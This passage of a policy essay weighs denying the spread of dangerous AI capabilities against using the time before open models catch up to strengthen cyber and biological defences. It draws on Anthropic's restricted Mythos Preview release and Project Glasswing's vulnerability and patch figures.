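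adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when people can clearly foresee the capability

Suppose tests in January show that the next generation of models will be able to carry out some attack. A closed model gains the ability in July, and an open one matches it the following March. Defenders who wait for the closed model have eight months to prepare, while those who act on the forecast have fourteen. Better forecasting can therefore add as much time as a restriction that delays the open model by six months, without taking anything away from lawful users.

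Toner suggests using the time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build the newest AI into defensive software, and plan for recovery after large attacks. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease and investing in vaccines. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that limiting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It recommends also reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

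Toner sees some value in input controls. She supports limited efforts to delay the spread of a dangerous capability, and thinks it helps that new frontier models stay private for months or years before open equivalents appear. She also thinks export controls on chips are much more realistic for limiting who can train frontier models, but useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

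### Where the two views differ

Toner understood Hendrycks and colleagues to want denial to last indefinitely. The expert version of their paper is closer to her position, accepting that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution but can buy time for society to become more resilient. Toner also suspects that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. Toner and Hendrycks's group disagree more about what to do if the delay is ending and the defences aren't ready. A government committed to denial would have to tighten its controls, whereas Toner would put most of the effort into defence from the beginning.

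Neither side is confident that defence will succeed. Toner admits that AI might advance too quickly, that infrastructure might prove too hard to secure, or that someone might find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. But she argues that lasting denial would fail anyway, so adaptation is the better option. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that an imperfect barrier is still worth having if one successful attack could start a pandemic.

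How much surveillance is acceptable depends largely on how bad that failure would be. Licensing data-centre chips mainly affects companies. But models that fit on one gaming card trail the frontier by perhaps a year or two, so denying a fixed capability for longer than that would mean monitoring home computers. Toner thinks the benefit would not justify this. Someone who believed that a single release could kill billions, as in Bostrom's extreme case, might accept the monitoring, but would still have to explain how a government could find every copy of a file.

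### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing so far to a test of an adaptation buffer. On 7 April 2026, the company announced that the model could find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploited them. It withheld the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access so they could repair their software first. The organisations included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

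In the title of a post that day, the independent developer Simon Willison said the restriction sounded necessary. Some sceptics called it a marketing strategy, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). AISI's tests found an unusually large jump in hacking ability, which suggests the restriction was more than marketing, although a company can restrict a dangerous model and also benefit from the publicity.

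By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. These companies can repair their own code and have the staff to do it.

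Progress was much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects by May. People then had to confirm each flaw, report it and write a repair, called a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the company's figures for May, and the dashboard itself gives those for November:

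| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher and counts only 217 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic's count of 629 includes patches from maintainers who never answered its reports. The larger number is a better measure of how much software has become safer, but it omits repairs Glasswing partners made to their own products because outsiders can't see them.

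Some of the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch may not need one. Maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, according to VulnCheck. They confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. Cornelißen reports that Anthropic's newer scanning service sent projects nearly 5,000 unchecked reports at their request. This gets warnings out sooner but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already short of time.

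VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could equally mean that the restriction worked, since attackers didn't have Mythos Preview and many of the flaws stayed secret until maintainers could fix them. The count will be more informative once attackers have models that can find the same flaws.

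### Months to patch and years to prepare

Anthropic said in May that high- and critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. That is much shorter than the four to ten months or so that open models have recently taken to catch up. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws reported by then, so the average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches.

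The pace since May is less encouraging. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws grew by about 149 a week and the number of known patches by about 23. At 23 patches a week, fixing the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more. This estimate is rough because some reports are wrong and maintainers may fix the most serious flaws first. Still, maintainers would have to work much faster to finish within a lag of a few months.

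A patch also protects only the people who install it. Developers usually wait about 45 days after releasing a patch before they publish details of the flaw, so users have time to update. That is long enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for a power plant that can't shut down its control system. The nonprofit Cloud Security Alliance warned in April that existing patch cycles "were not built for this environment", IT Brew reports.

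Moonshot published Kimi K3 in late July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ledger listed only 202 of the open-source flaws as fixed in early September, though the ledger misses many repairs. K3 was much worse than the leading closed models at turning flaws into working attacks, so the buffer for those skills had probably not ended. If open models take four to ten months to match Mythos Preview, they will do so between August 2026 and February 2027.

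Project Glasswing therefore gave large software companies an advantage but had much less visible effect on volunteer projects. In August, Anthropic responded to part of this problem by announcing a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). It also let more customers scan their code with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and receive the results without direct access to the model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026).

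The next buffer may be better used for basic security than for finding more flaws. The attackers CrowdStrike studied mostly exploited common weaknesses that victims could already have fixed. Anthropic itself recommends basic measures such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping good records of network activity, which help even when a patch is late. A hospital can introduce these within months, without access to a frontier model.

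Biological defences take much longer. Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, a record, but they could build on years of research into related viruses. Making and distributing enough doses for the world took much longer. Hospitals also ran short of masks and gowns in early 2020 because manufacturers couldn't expand production quickly enough. A government that waits for a dangerous model to appear before it orders equipment or builds vaccine factories is unlikely to be ready by the time an open model has the same capabilities.

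Toner thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun by early 2025. The laboratory trial that followed found no clear effect on novices, so her warning may have come well before the capability and left time to prepare. But governments have been slow to use that time. The new American rules on DNA orders, only one of the measures she suggests, won't fully apply until October 2027.

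This makes delay more valuable for biology than for hacking, because each extra year allows preparations that can't happen in a few months.

### Waiting for a smaller attack

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* instead recommends letting open models spread and responding after the first small disaster. The post argues that people resist preparing for a threat but react strongly once it has hurt someone. It predicts that criminals will do billions of dollars of damage by hacking before governments intervene, but will not bring down the internet. It also predicts that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, which would give governments a warning.

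The argument is reasonable for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most victims recover, but much weaker for biological weapons. Even by the post's account, biological attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt one during the period when AI helps only a little. After a first attack, a government could ban new releases, but it couldn't recall the model the attacker had used or produce a vaccine immediately.

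### The costs of restriction

Restricting a model gives whoever controls access to it power over everyone else. Anthropic chose which organisations could prepare with Mythos Preview, and its partners included some of the richest companies in the world. Astral Codex Ten warns that people who depend on closed models could become "corporate serfs", because the company decides what they may do, whereas an open model belongs to its user.

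*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) raises a similar concern about countries. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15%, and only 30 countries host public cloud regions with AI chips. An open model lets a government elsewhere adapt AI to its own language and institutions without sending its citizens' data abroad. Waiting a few months for an open model does such a country limited harm, but permanent denial would leave it dependent on foreign companies.

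Lasting controls also need constant enforcement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments that tried to deny published weights to small groups might need similar efforts and achieve much less control.

Research can also suffer, including research into defences. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) acknowledges that broad access to capable AI might help scientists find countermeasures sooner. It suggests letting trusted institutions use sensitive systems through a monitored cloud service that checks identities, keeps records and can cut people off. Hendrycks and colleagues' exception for verified virologists would work similarly. Such access would preserve much valuable research, but a good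 scientist at a little-known university might struggle to get approval.

Gomes also claims that restricting open models without providing supervised alternatives pushes people towards less visible ones. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a 2025 survey in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had banned.

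This evidence is indirect. Smuggling shows that restrictions create a black market in chips, and the survey shows that office workers ignore inconvenient rules, but neither shows whether restricting model weights makes terrorists or criminals harder to detect. Gomes accepts that some people will try to evade oversight even if supervised alternatives exist, and those people are the main concern here.

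He is more convincing about ordinary users. If a hospital can't get a suitable model from a supervised service, it may turn to an unsafe copy or a provider with no safeguards. Affordable, supervised access would reduce that risk and make it easier for providers to notice the unusual customers who remained.

Gomes would rather allow weights to spread and build checks into the chips that run them. These checks would face the same difficulties as other chip locks. Until they exist, publishing weights also lets people use the models unobserved.
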